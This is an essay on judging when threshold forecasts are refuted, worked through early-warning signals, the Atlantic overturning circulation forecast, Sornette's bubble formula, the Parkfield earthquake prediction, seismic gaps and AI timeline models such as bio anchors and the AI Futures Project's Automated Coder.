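Some threshold claims imply changes in a system before it reaches θ, even while the outcome stays the same. In a common kind of tipping, the forces that bring a system back to normal weaken as it nears the threshold, so it recovers more slowly from each disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down.

Suppose that wind and rain disturb a lake's algae every week, and that a share k of any departure from normal remains a week later. The correlation between one week's algae level and the next (the autocorrelation) is then k, and the variance is s²/(1 − k²), where s is the typical size of a weekly disturbance. If k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance takes about six and a half weeks to shrink by half instead of one, and the variance becomes about four times as large. A researcher can look for both changes while the lake is still clear. The rival hypothesis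 that the lake responds smoothly to phosphorus gives no reason to expect either.

The warning comes late, though. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) uses a model of this kind of tipping in which the speed of recovery is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold. When the driver has covered three-quarters of that distance, recovery is still half as fast as at the start, so half of the slowing happens in the last quarter. A claimant who expects a lake to tip in 2040 can therefore calculate how much slower recovery should be in 2030, and may find that ten years of weekly samples wouldn't be enough to detect the difference.

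Researchers have often tested warning signs on past collapses, such as abrupt shifts in the ancient climate. Boettiger and Hastings argue that this makes the signs look better than they are. They simulated animal populations that die out once they fall below a critical size. Births and deaths were random and the environment stayed constant, so no driver was pushing the populations towards a threshold. Even so, 266 of them collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings then measured whether variance and autocorrelation were rising just before each collapse. Many of these populations showed a much stronger upward trend than simulated populations that hadn't been selected for collapsing.

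A stable population can reach the critical size only through an unusual string of losses, which raises both the variance and the correlation between neighbouring measurements. A researcher who studies only systems that collapsed selects these strings and may mistake them for signs of an approaching threshold. Boettiger and Hastings compare this to the prosecutor's fallacy. In a 1968 Californian case, an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the description of the culprit at less than 1 in 12 million. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction because a low chance of matching by accident doesn't make a person who matches unlikely to be innocent, since several people in a city of millions may match.

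Suppose variance rose before 16 of 20 historical collapses, but would also have risen before 12 of 20 collapses caused by bad luck alone. The likelihood ratio is then only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so the rise is weak evidence of an approaching threshold. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can follow every replicate, not just those that collapsed. Testing a more specific prediction also helps. Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to the same 266 populations, and none showed a significant movement towards the threshold. They warn that even this method may not fully avoid the problem.

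A warning sign can also be absent when the threshold is real. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, review cases in which a system shifts abruptly without slowing down first, and others in which it slows down without shifting. The same sign can therefore be a warning in one system and reassuring in another. So "no slowing by 2035" can serve as a kill condition only for a thesis that specifies the kind of tipping in advance, because an ecologist who chooses the kind after seeing the data can explain any result.

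The best-known forecast based on warning signs concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation. In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen, a climate scientist, and Susanne Ditlevsen, a statistician, both at the University of Copenhagen, estimated that it would tip in 2057, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Quanta Magazine reports that they distrusted their first results because the date was so early, and that they reworked the method several times but the date didn't change much.

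The predicted tipping date depends on three assumptions: that the circulation will tip at all, that it will do so in the common way that produces critical slowing down, and that sea-surface temperatures in one patch of ocean south-west of Greenland reveal its state. Scientists have no good direct measure of the circulation going back to the 1870s, when the temperature record begins. The early temperature readings, taken from buckets that whalers lowered into the sea, are irregular and of doubtful accuracy.

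The climate researcher Maya Ben-Yami argued in a reply that the data were too uncertain to support any date. If the circulation tips in a different way than the method assumes, or the temperatures are a poor guide to it, the estimated date could be hundreds or even thousands of years later. Susanne Ditlevsen accepted many of the criticisms. She said that she and her brother had tried other temperature records and corrected for possible biases, and had got roughly the same answer. That rules out some errors in the data, but not a mistake about the kind of tipping, since every version assumes the same kind. Their method also can't show that the circulation won't tip, because it assumes that it will.

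Waiting would test the forecast very slowly. If 2057 is its midpoint, the circulation has a 0.5 probability of still running then under the forecast, compared with 1 under a rival forecast that it never tips. If it is still running, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, which is weak evidence against the forecast. If it is still running in 2095, the ratio would be 0.025, assuming the 5% probability outside the forecast's range is split evenly between the two ends. The Ditlevsens could offer an earlier test by publishing the variance and autocorrelation that their model predicts for 2040, together with the range they would expect if the circulation were stable.

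### A model that names its own date

The physicist Didier Sornette, at ETH Zurich, developed a formula for financial bubbles that includes the date on which they should end. He calls it the log-periodic power law singularity model. In its usual form, the price p of an asset follows

ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + D(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) + φ)

where tc is the critical date, at which the bubble is most likely to give way to a crash or to slower growth. B is negative, and m must lie between 0 and 1. The other symbols set the level, size and timing of a wobble around the main curve.

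The middle term makes growth speed up. With m = 0.5, B = −1, time in years, and the wobble ignored, the price is growing at a rate of 25% a year four years before tc, 50% one year before, and 100% three months before. The price at tc is finite, but its growth rate becomes infinite there, so the pattern can't continue past that date.

The wobble gives the model its most distinctive prediction. In Sornette's explanation, traders alternate between copying one another and trying to outguess one another, and the cycles get shorter as the critical date, tc, approaches. The time left before tc shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω) from one peak to the next. Fits to price data from before past crashes have typically given ω between 6 and 8. At ω = 7 the factor is about 2.5, so peaks might come 25, 10 and 4 months before tc. An investor could look for this pattern while prices are still rising.

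Sornette's group has also taken unusual care to prove that it made its forecasts in advance. In the Financial Bubble Experiment, which began in November 2009, it first published only a digital fingerprint of its diagnoses (a code that would change if anybody altered the text), then released the diagnoses six months later. The second round covered 27 assets and, for 25 of them, gave a window of dates in which the group expected the bubble to end.

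The fingerprint rules out editing after the event, but the forecaster's hits must still be compared with chance. Every asset has a highest price in any six-month period, so if the forecaster's windows cover a third of that period, windows placed at random would catch the peak for about 8 of 25 assets.

The group's openly published forecasts have had mixed results. In July 2009 Sornette and colleagues wrote that the boom in Chinese shares would most probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month, so the warning was good, but the window was about a week early. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou used a version of the formula for falling markets to predict a severe decline in American shares that would last until the first half of 2004, but the S&P 500 rose by about a quarter in 2003.

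The statistical evidence for the wobble is disputed. In 2001 the economist James Feigenbaum reanalysed American share prices before the crash of October 1987 and found that the wobble was not statistically significant without the last year of data. Sornette and Anders Johansen replied that it was naive to study a critical point after removing the data closest to it. They may well be right about how to test the theory, since the formula predicts that the signal will be clearest near tc. But an investor who wanted a year's warning in October 1986 would have had only the data that Feigenbaum used.

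In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey proposed in 2026 that AI forecasters borrow the formula. Runchey complains that METR commits to exponential growth but doesn't say which results would make it abandon the curve instead of adjusting the growth rate. Runchey replaces ln p, the logarithm of the price, with the logarithm of the time horizon. With m = 1 and no wobble, the formula gives METR's exponential. With m between 0 and 1, growth is faster than exponential up to a critical date.

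Runchey expects a wobble for a reason similar to Sornette's. A few laboratories watch one another and alternate between racing to release models and pausing to train, review and raise money. If competition intensifies, each cycle should be shorter than the one before. Evenly spaced releases would count against the idea, and so would releases that speed up without the regular shortening of the cycles that the formula requires.

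Runchey didn't fit the formula, because METR's series is too short to estimate seven parameters with useful confidence intervals. Instead, Runchey publicly commits to dropping the hypothesis for this measure, and saying so in writing, if a competent practitioner fits the formula to METR's data within twelve months and finds m outside the range from 0 to 1, or no significant wobble. If the fit gives an m in that range, a significant wobble and a critical date that holds up on data not used for fitting, Runchey will treat the hypothesis as live.

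Few threshold claims about AI come with conditions as explicit as these, which include most parts of a kill condition. But they don't name a judge. "A competent practitioner" could be anyone, and two practitioners might choose different systems or starting dates and get different values of m. The conditions also set no consequence if nobody does the work in time.

"Significant" also needs a definition. If there is no wobble (D = 0), ω and φ have no definite values. This is the Davies problem, which also invalidates ordinary tests for a threshold. The practitioner would have to simulate how large a wobble the search finds in data without one, as Hansen did for debt. With so few data points, the result would probably be insignificant even if the hypothesis were true, and the commitment could then kill a true thesis. Runchey should therefore set a minimum number of systems or state how large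 a wobble the test must be able to detect.

The formula also implies less about the critical date than Runchey suggests. When m is between 0 and 1, the horizon at tc is finite and its logarithm is A, although the essay describes the critical date as the point at which the horizon stops being a finite, meaningful number. A therefore gives the forecast horizon on the critical date, whereas the essay treats it as a constant without diagnostic value that should land near today's level. A practitioner who fits the formula should publish A along with the date, because a claim that the horizon will be 400 hours when growth breaks off can fail even if the date turns out to be right.

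Runchey also recommends Sornette's idea of dragon-kings, which raises a deeper difficulty. Dragon-kings are the most extreme events, and Sornette argues that many of them arise from a different mechanism than ordinary events, such as a feedback that operates only in certain conditions. Runchey infers that transformative AI might come from a mechanism that isn't yet visible in the current trend. If so, no formula fitted to time horizons could predict it, and the absence of a wobble would not be evidence against it. A forecaster who believes this has to monitor the mechanism directly, for example by measuring how much each generation of AI systems shortens the work of building the next.

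## When does a missed date refute the claim?

Suppose the bridge engineer says in 2027 that there is a 90% chance of a jam, defined as at least 50 stopped cars, before the end of 2030. That forecast leaves a 10% chance of no jam, so a miss would not refute the engineer's thesis by itself. It would still count against the thesis, but how much would depend on the probability the rival thesis gave to no jam.

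A councillor thinks that accidents cause jams, whatever the traffic, and gives the same event 30%. No jam happened, an outcome with a probability of 0.1 under the engineer's thesis and 0.7 under the councillor's, so the likelihood ratio is 1/7. A resident who began by thinking both theses equally likely should now give the engineer's thesis odds of 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%. A jam would have given a ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, and moved the resident less, to 75%, because the councillor also thought a jam quite possible.

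How confident someone is after the miss depends on how confident they were before it. Someone who was 90% confident in the engineer had odds of 9 to 1, and the miss reduces them to 9 to 7, or 56%. That person can accept the arithmetic and still believe the thesis. The two sides should therefore agree in advance how small a likelihood ratio counts as a refutation, just as they would agree on a cut-off for an effect size. If they choose 1/20, the miss in 2030 isn't enough to refute the claim. Against a rival forecast of 30%, no miss would be enough unless the engineer had given the event a probability of at least 96.5%.

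The engineer can get a sharper test by naming a later date. If the engineer gives a jam 99% by the end of 2033 and the councillor gives it 70%, a miss has a likelihood ratio of 1/30. The engineer can also forecast jams on several bridges. If the probabilities are 90% and 30% for each of two bridges and the misses are independent, two misses multiply the odds by 1/49 and lower the resident's probability for the engineer's claim from 50% to 2%.

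### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, says a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have produced a less favourable result had the claim been false. If a jam occurred by 2030, the engineer's thesis would have passed a middling test, since it would have failed 70% of the time if the councillor were right. Mayo is critical of attaching probabilities to hypotheses, so she wouldn't put the resident's belief at 75%. But she would also want to know how often a jam would occur if the engineer were wrong.

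A precise forecast can still be a weak test. Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* gives a model forecast of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more during 1996, with exact times, depths, coordinates and data sources. The coordinates enclose most of California and some of its surroundings, where such earthquakes happen about 1.5 times a year, so the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. A worthless theory would therefore fail this test only 22% of the time.

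A claimant who changes what counts as the outcome afterwards also makes a test less severe. Suppose the engineer will accept any of four independent events as "the jam", and each has a 30% chance if the councillor is right. At least one will then happen 76% of the time, so the engineer's thesis has only a 24% chance of failing when it is wrong. The engineer may still sincerely describe the result as a successful forecast.

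### Two meanings of "not yet"

When the date passes without a jam, the engineer and the councillor can both say "not yet", but they mean different things. If accidents have the same chance of causing a jam every year, say 1 in 10, the average wait is ten years at the start and still ten years after a quiet decade. Each quiet year moves the expected date a year later, which is consistent with the theory.

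The engineer is waiting for traffic to reach 60 cars a minute. If traffic grows by the forecast ten cars a minute each year, the expected date should stay at 2030. If the engineer moves it to 2033, either traffic has grown more slowly than forecast, which the council's counters can confirm, or the engineer has raised the threshold θ. Slower growth refutes the date but not the threshold. If traffic grows as forecast and the engineer still postpones the date, the delay counts against the claim.

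An engineer who was openly unsure about θ can legitimately move the expected date somewhat later. In *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, Sornette and Knopoff work out how the expected wait changes with time since the last event for several patterns of gaps between events. The table applies their results to four invented cases, each with an initial expected date of year 10.

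| Quiet years so far | Known θ, driver on schedule | Crossing equally likely at any time up to year 20 | Constant chance, average wait of 10 years | Very uneven gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 5 | year 10 | year 12.5 | year 15 | year 17.5 |
| 10 | due now | year 15 | year 20 | year 25 |
| 15 | refuted | year 17.5 | year 25 | year 32.5 |

In the third column, the expected date moves later by half a year for each year without the event, but the last possible date stays at year 20. When a forecast keeps moving, as forecasts about AI can, that last date is the one to watch. In the final column, the gaps vary so widely that a long time without the event suggests a long gap, so the expected remaining wait grows.

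Quiet years can also be evidence against a particular constant chance. At 1 in 10 a year, thirty quiet years have a probability of about 4%, so they are good evidence against that rate. They aren't evidence against constant chances in general, because a lower rate would fit. Sornette and Knopoff point out that a forecaster who has to estimate the rate from the record will expect a longer wait after every quiet year, even when the true chance never changes. They also warn that the answer depends on how often very long gaps occur, which a short record can't establish. A forecaster with five or six past events therefore can't expect to choose a column from the data, and should name one before the wait begins.

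### The earthquake due by 1993

Seismologists made this kind of commitment at Parkfield, a small community on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at intervals of 12 to 32 years that averaged about 22. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) reports that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had the same epicentre and magnitude, and that a magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before each.

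Bakun and Lindh explained the earthquakes with a threshold. North-west of Parkfield the two sides of the fault creep past each other steadily, and to the south-east they have been locked since a great earthquake in 1857. The patch in between sticks while the rock around it moves, so strain builds up. They assumed that the patch fell behind by 2.8 centimetres a year and slipped 60 centimetres in each earthquake, so the earthquakes would come about 21 years apart. The driver was the stress on the patch, and θ was the stress at which the patch had to fail.

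The simplest theory of this kind, the time-predictable model, says that a larger slip in one earthquake means a longer wait for the next. It already had a problem at Parkfield, where the earthquakes of 1922 and 1934 had similar slip but the waits that followed were 12 and 32 years respectively. Bakun and Lindh adjusted the model to allow an occasional early earthquake if something triggered it before the stress reached θ. They suggested that a magnitude 5.0 foreshock had done so in 1934, 55 hours before the main shock. But under the adjusted model, they wrote, "there can be no late characteristic Parkfield earthquakes", where "characteristic" means of the usual type for that section of fault.

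They then left out the 1934 earthquake and fitted a straight line to the dates of the other five, still counting 1966 as the sixth in the series. The line put the seventh at the beginning of 1988, with a 95% margin of 5.2 years either way, so they expected it before 1993. The same calculation with all six earthquakes gives 1983 with a much wider margin, nearly 17 years either way, so the window stays open until the end of 1999.

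Bakun and Lindh were more cautious in an endnote. They called the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited" because it came from so few earthquakes. They also reported another analysis that gave the earthquake a 67% chance of happening by the spring of 1993, compared with 31% under a rival model with a constant chance.

On 5 April 1985 the US Geological Survey (USGS) announced that state and federal panels had reviewed and accepted the forecast (USGS, 1985). It was the first earthquake prediction that the federal panel, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), had approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*.

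The USGS and the state of California each paid $1 million to begin installing instruments. A laser system measured distances of 5 to 8 kilometres across the fault several times a week, to within about a millimetre. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect a change of one part in a billion over a few hours, and creepmeters recorded surface movement of the fault. Scientists also monitored water wells and magnetic fields. They hoped to record the earthquake from close by and, if there were warning signs, to predict it hours or days ahead.

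They set up a scale of alerts from D to A. In October 1992, a small earthquake under the place where the 1966 rupture began set off the first A-level alert, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. State officials notified local governments in less than an hour. The expected earthquake did not come within those three days or by the end of the year.

### What the miss counted for

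How much the miss counted against the forecast depends on which of the published probabilities one uses, and nobody had said beforehand which would decide the matter. Jackson uses 95% for the forecast and 37% for a rival that assumes a constant 1 in 22 chance each year for ten years. The likelihood ratio of a miss is then 0.05/0.63, or about 0.08, and a reader who began at even odds ends with 7% confidence in the forecast. With the endnote's 67% and 31%, the ratio is 0.48 and the same reader ends with 32%.

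A successful forecast would also have proved little. A magnitude 6 earthquake in 1990 would have raised a 50% probability to 72% using the first pair of figures and 68% using the second. Jackson concludes that such an earthquake would not have been enough to reject the rival constant-chance hypothesis. He adds that nobody had rigorously defined the predicted event, although in this case it was clear that no earthquake qualified.

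In 1992 NEPEC set up a working group to evaluate the experiment. In *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993), the group conceded that the model behind the forecast was too simple. Survey data had shown that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes were not identical. The group also said that the original calculation should have included the chance that the model was wrong, as well as the scatter of the dates around the line. If Bakun and Lindh had given their model a 70% chance of being right, and put the chance of an earthquake at 95% if it was right and 37% if it was wrong, their forecast would have been 78%. A miss would then have cut the model's probability of being right from 70% to 16%.

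The group rejected the idea that the experiment had "failed". This is reasonable if "the experiment" means the instruments, which were still in the place in the United States most likely to record a moderate earthquake. But the forecast still failed, because the earthquake had not happened even though, as the group noted, the fault had by then accumulated about as much strain as it released in 1966.

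As Jackson observed, most scientists involved in the forecast responded by changing the model's parameters instead of abandoning the theory. Estimates in 1993 clustered around a 10% chance each year, which is much harder to refute. If the chance had stayed at 10%, the probability of a wait as long as the actual one would have been 29%.

Others interpreted the same quiet period in the opposite way. *The longer it has been since the last earthquake* had estimated a 34% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield within five years, and calculated that this chance would fall with every quiet year after 1988. Its method treated the average gap between earthquakes as uncertain, so a long quiet period was evidence that the average gap was long. On a strict threshold view, each quiet year should have made the earthquake more likely.

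### September 2004

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the last one and more than eleven years after the window had closed. Its magnitude was 6.0, and it broke the stretch of fault that scientists expected. But it ran from south-east to north-west, unlike those of 1922, 1934 and 1966, and it had no foreshocks, according to the California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN). No previous earthquake had been so well recorded, yet Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in their *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that none of the sensors recorded a statistically significant warning.

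Harris and Arrowsmith concluded that the time-predictable model had not worked at Parkfield. Several teams had used survey data to calculate when the patch would regain the strain it lost in 1966, and all found that it had done so long before 2004. Harris and Arrowsmith also considered a larger earthquake in 1983 at Coalinga, 40 kilometres away, which had altered the stress on the fault. Bakun and Lindh had said in 1985 that its effect on the date was unknown, and later calculations put the delay at up to a few years. The delay was an auxiliary assumption named in advance, so it could fairly excuse a miss in 1993, but it couldn't explain a wait until 2004.

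Parkfield then tested a second threshold claim, the slip-predictable model. In this model, an earthquake releases all the strain down to a fixed lower level, so a longer wait produces a larger earthquake. Stein (2002), in *Parkfield's unfulfilled promise*, had written that the site could no longer confirm time-predictability but could still test slip-predictability. After a 38-year wait, the model predicted much more slip than in 1966. The earthquake was the usual size, and Harris and Arrowsmith judged this model unsatisfactory too.

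Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, were harsher. They argued that the 2004 earthquake failed to match the prediction in character as well as date, and that an event of that general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. They also complained that official hazard estimates had since adopted modified versions of the model, in which fault sections affect one another and the parameters are uncertain. These versions are harder to refute because they have more adjustable parameters.

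Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, had earlier asked whether the sequence's apparent regularity could be a product of selection. Many faults in California and elsewhere have only a handful of recorded earthquakes, and some will look regular by luck. Searching the catalogues for the most regular sequence therefore has the same problem as searching for the best θ.

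None of this shows that earthquakes strike at random. Harris and Arrowsmith allowed that the timing at Parkfield may not be random. Rubinstein et al. (2012) found that repeating earthquakes, which break the same patch of a fault again and again, are neither time-predictable nor slip-predictable. But they also noted that the constant-chance model was the only common model that scientists could reject for most such sequences. If a kill condition tests a claim against only one rival, both the claim and the rival can therefore turn out to be wrong.

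### Testing the gaps around the Pacific

Applying the same reasoning to many faults at once gives a much stronger test than applying it to one fault, which gives only one result every few decades. According to the seismic-gap hypothesis, a section of fault is safer just after a large earthquake and becomes more dangerous as time passes. The gaps are the sections that have gone longest without a large earthquake. In 1979 the seismologist William McCann and three colleagues sorted 125 zones around the Pacific by their potential for large earthquakes, with red for the highest and green for the lowest.

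Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, compared this map with the more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above that followed within ten years, and rejected the hypothesis. In a 1993 reply, two of the map's makers, Stuart Nishenko and Lynn Sykes, disputed this reading of the forecast and said it was meant for earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above.

Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, repeated the test with twenty years of data, using both magnitudes. About 48% of the orange and green zones had an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more. Only four or five of the 17 red zones did, depending on the catalogue. The 1979 map ranked the zones without giving probabilities, so the testers had to supply some. If a red zone was 1.5 times as likely to have an earthquake as the others, the chance of five or fewer was about 1 in 3,000. Exactly five would be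 about 220 times as probable if red zones had the same chance of an earthquake as the others than if they were 1.5 times as likely to have one.

The evidence at magnitude 7.5 is weaker but still counts against the hypothesis. The observed result had a 2% chance if red zones were 1.5 times as dangerous as the others, and a 0.1% chance if they were twice as dangerous. So the defenders' reply didn't save the hypothesis. The reply also came after the first ten years of results, and Rong and colleagues say the 1979 forecast clearly specified magnitude 7 or greater.

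Nishenko had meanwhile published a far more testable version, with a magnitude and a probability for each zone. Kagan and Jackson (1995) tested its first five years in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, and Rong and colleagues tested its first ten, for 98 zones. The probabilities add up to about 17.5 zones with a qualifying earthquake. A rival forecast, which gave each zone a constant chance based on past earthquakes nearby, implied 3.3. Five zones had a qualifying earthquake.

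To see whether bad luck could explain the shortfall, Rong and colleagues simulated the decade 100,000 times, with each zone's chance of being filled set to its forecast probability. Fewer than 2.5% of the simulations had five or fewer filled zones. They also found that, on the catalogue more favourable to Nishenko, the actual pattern of filled and empty zones was roughly 60,000 times as probable under the rival forecast as under Nishenko's.

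Because magnitude estimates are uncertain, they then also counted earthquakes up to half a unit smaller than the forecast size. This raised the number of filled zones to 12 or 13, which was compatible with Nishenko's total. But the earthquakes were in the wrong zones, and the forecast still did worse than its rival. A total can be right by chance, so a kill condition that covers many places should score where the events happen as well as how many there are.

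The failed claim was that large earthquakes recur on a rough schedule and leave their neighbourhood safer. Rong and colleagues said they were not challenging the theory that earthquakes release accumulated strain. Jackson and Kagan (2011), in *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps*, call simple versions of the gap theory "no longer tenable" and say that nobody has yet stated the modified versions in a rigorously testable way.

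Individual successes keep the idea attractive. In 2011 geologists described a 260-kilometre gap on the Sagaing Fault in Myanmar and estimated that it could produce an earthquake of about magnitude 7.9, as doc.surf's *Seismic gap* recounts. On 28 March 2025 the gap broke in a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. The warning was useful, and the estimated size was close. But measuring how much this supports the hypothesis also requires counting the gaps that stayed quiet and the large earthquakes that struck elsewhere. Jackson and Kagan noted in 2011 that many large earthquakes had struck elsewhere.

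### Fixing the rules before the earthquakes

Jackson's rules for a fair test are strict because people are tempted to redraw a forecast when an earthquake falls near its edge. The forecaster has to fix the period, area, depth and magnitude range, and the catalogue that will be used to judge the result. Different catalogues give different magnitudes for the same earthquake, so Jackson's example even specifies the date of the catalogue version. Nobody may adjust a parameter during the test. If the forecast needs updating after each earthquake, the forecaster writes down the updating rule beforehand. Saying what would end the test early also helps.

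The rival forecast needs as much care, because a fair one has to include what everybody already knows, such as where earthquakes are common and that one often follows another. Jackson describes an algorithm called M8, which apparently predicted 39 of 44 strong earthquakes with alarms that covered only 20% of the available space and time. Random alarms with the same coverage would catch about nine. But most strong earthquakes happen in a small part of the map, so alarms declared at random times in the most active regions would also catch many more than nine, which makes beating random alarms a less severe test than it looks.

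For forecasts that cover many zones, Jackson sets two limits on the number of successes. Results above the first limit refute the rival, because the rival would produce that many successes less than 5% of the time. Results at or below the second refute the forecast, because the forecast would produce so few less than 5% of the time. If the forecast and its rival are close together, some results will fall between the limits and refute neither. If they are far apart, a result in the middle can refute both. The forecasters can calculate these ranges in advance to see whether the test is worth running.

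Seismologists have since built institutions around such rules. In California, the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project ran a contest from 2006 to the end of 2010. Each team stated in advance how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more it expected in each 0.1-degree cell of a grid. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which grew out of that project, set up testing centres in several countries. The centres run the forecasters' software and compare the results with agreed catalogues, so forecasters don't judge their own models.

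In the Californian contest, 31 qualifying earthquakes occurred. The most successful forecast, by Agnès Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, was simply a smoothed map of where small earthquakes had happened before. It did not depend on time or on any threshold. However, most of the 31 earthquakes were well below magnitude 6, so the result is only weak evidence about when a long-locked section of a major fault will break.

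## Would anything refute the thresholds in AI timeline forecasts?

AI forecasters have nothing like the seismologists' testing centres, but several have published their thresholds in enough detail for outsiders to examine. For each forecast, we can identify the driver, the threshold level θ and the outcome, then ask whether the forecaster fixed θ beforehand and what result would count against it.

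### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The driver was effective computing power, the number of arithmetic operations developers spend on training their largest system, multiplied by an allowance for better algorithms. Cotra based the threshold, θ, on biology. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person takes a billion seconds (about 30 years) to grow up, a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Repeating all of evolution would take about 10⁴¹. Cotra took a weighted average of several such "biological anchors" and calculated that computing power would reach it in the 2050s, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts.

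These thresholds weren't circular, because they came from estimates about brains and evolution that anybody could dispute without waiting for transformative AI. But they ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, a gap that would take 17 years to cross even if effective computing power grew tenfold every year.

The forecast underestimated the growth of effective computing power, which drives its predictions. In 2025 John Crox compared a later version of the model with data from the research group Epoch AI, which put that growth at 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in computing power with a 3-fold gain from better algorithms. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices but had allowed for only 30% a year from algorithms, the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

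Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing about 68% a year. She reduced this rate because she thought researchers might progress faster on narrow, well-defined tests than on anything transformative. Later research found that algorithms improve more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the obvious gains, than at the frontier.

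The assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the date considerably. Suppose θ is 10³³. GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, leaving a factor of 10¹⁰ to go. At 10.7-fold growth a year, which assumes algorithms improve by 200% a year, that takes just under ten years. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, it takes about fifteen.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the 2050s are no longer plausible as a central forecast, but that the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. That impression doesn't test the anchors, and a fairer test is whether anything like an Industrial Revolution followed when AI passed each one. At the growth rates in the report card, effective computing power passed the lowest anchor, 10²⁴, about a year after GPT-3, and nothing of the kind followed, so that anchor failed. At the same rates, it wouldn't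 reach 10⁴¹ until about 2037, so a defender could still fall back on plenty of higher anchors. Cotra's published weights limit this, because each anchor that AI passes without effect should lose its share of the probability.

### The Automated Coder and its required time horizon

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, and the group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027 in the scenario, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had.

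AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its main milestone, the Automated Coder, as an AI that a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice, so somebody would have to ask its managers which they would choose, or agree on an observable sign of their preference.

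The driver was METR's time horizon at 80% success, and θ was the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo's median for θ was three years of human work until April 2026, when he cut it to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". In the same update, his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

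The lower θ accounts for only part of the change in Kokotajlo's date. Going from a one-year horizon to a three-year horizon takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which brings the date forward by more than a year over the nine or ten doublings still to go.

The assumption about whether the doublings speed up is even more influential. The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. The table shows its effect in a simplified version of the model. This version starts from an 80% horizon of 4 hours, Naam's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. It assumes that the next doubling takes four months and that a working year is 2,000 hours.

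| Each doubling takes | Time to reach 1 year of work | Time to reach 3 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 25 months | 27 months |
| the same time | 36 months | 42 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 54 months | 69 months |

In the top row, the choice of θ hardly matters because infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The effect is even larger in the full model. Thomas Kwa of METR found that this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, METR). Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter well.

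The measurements support that suspicion. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, five doublings take about 16 months, compared with 20 months at a constant pace. To tell the two paces apart, a forecaster needs to know each system's horizon to within a fraction of a doubling. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is more than three and a half doublings wide, and Lee quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". As with the ceiling of the failed S-curve, today's data can't determine the number the date depends on.

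### From hours of work to productivity

By August the group had concluded that its threshold was weak. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other drivers, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until uplift reaches the level required for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows what happens when one of the three estimates changes.

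| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Required uplift | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
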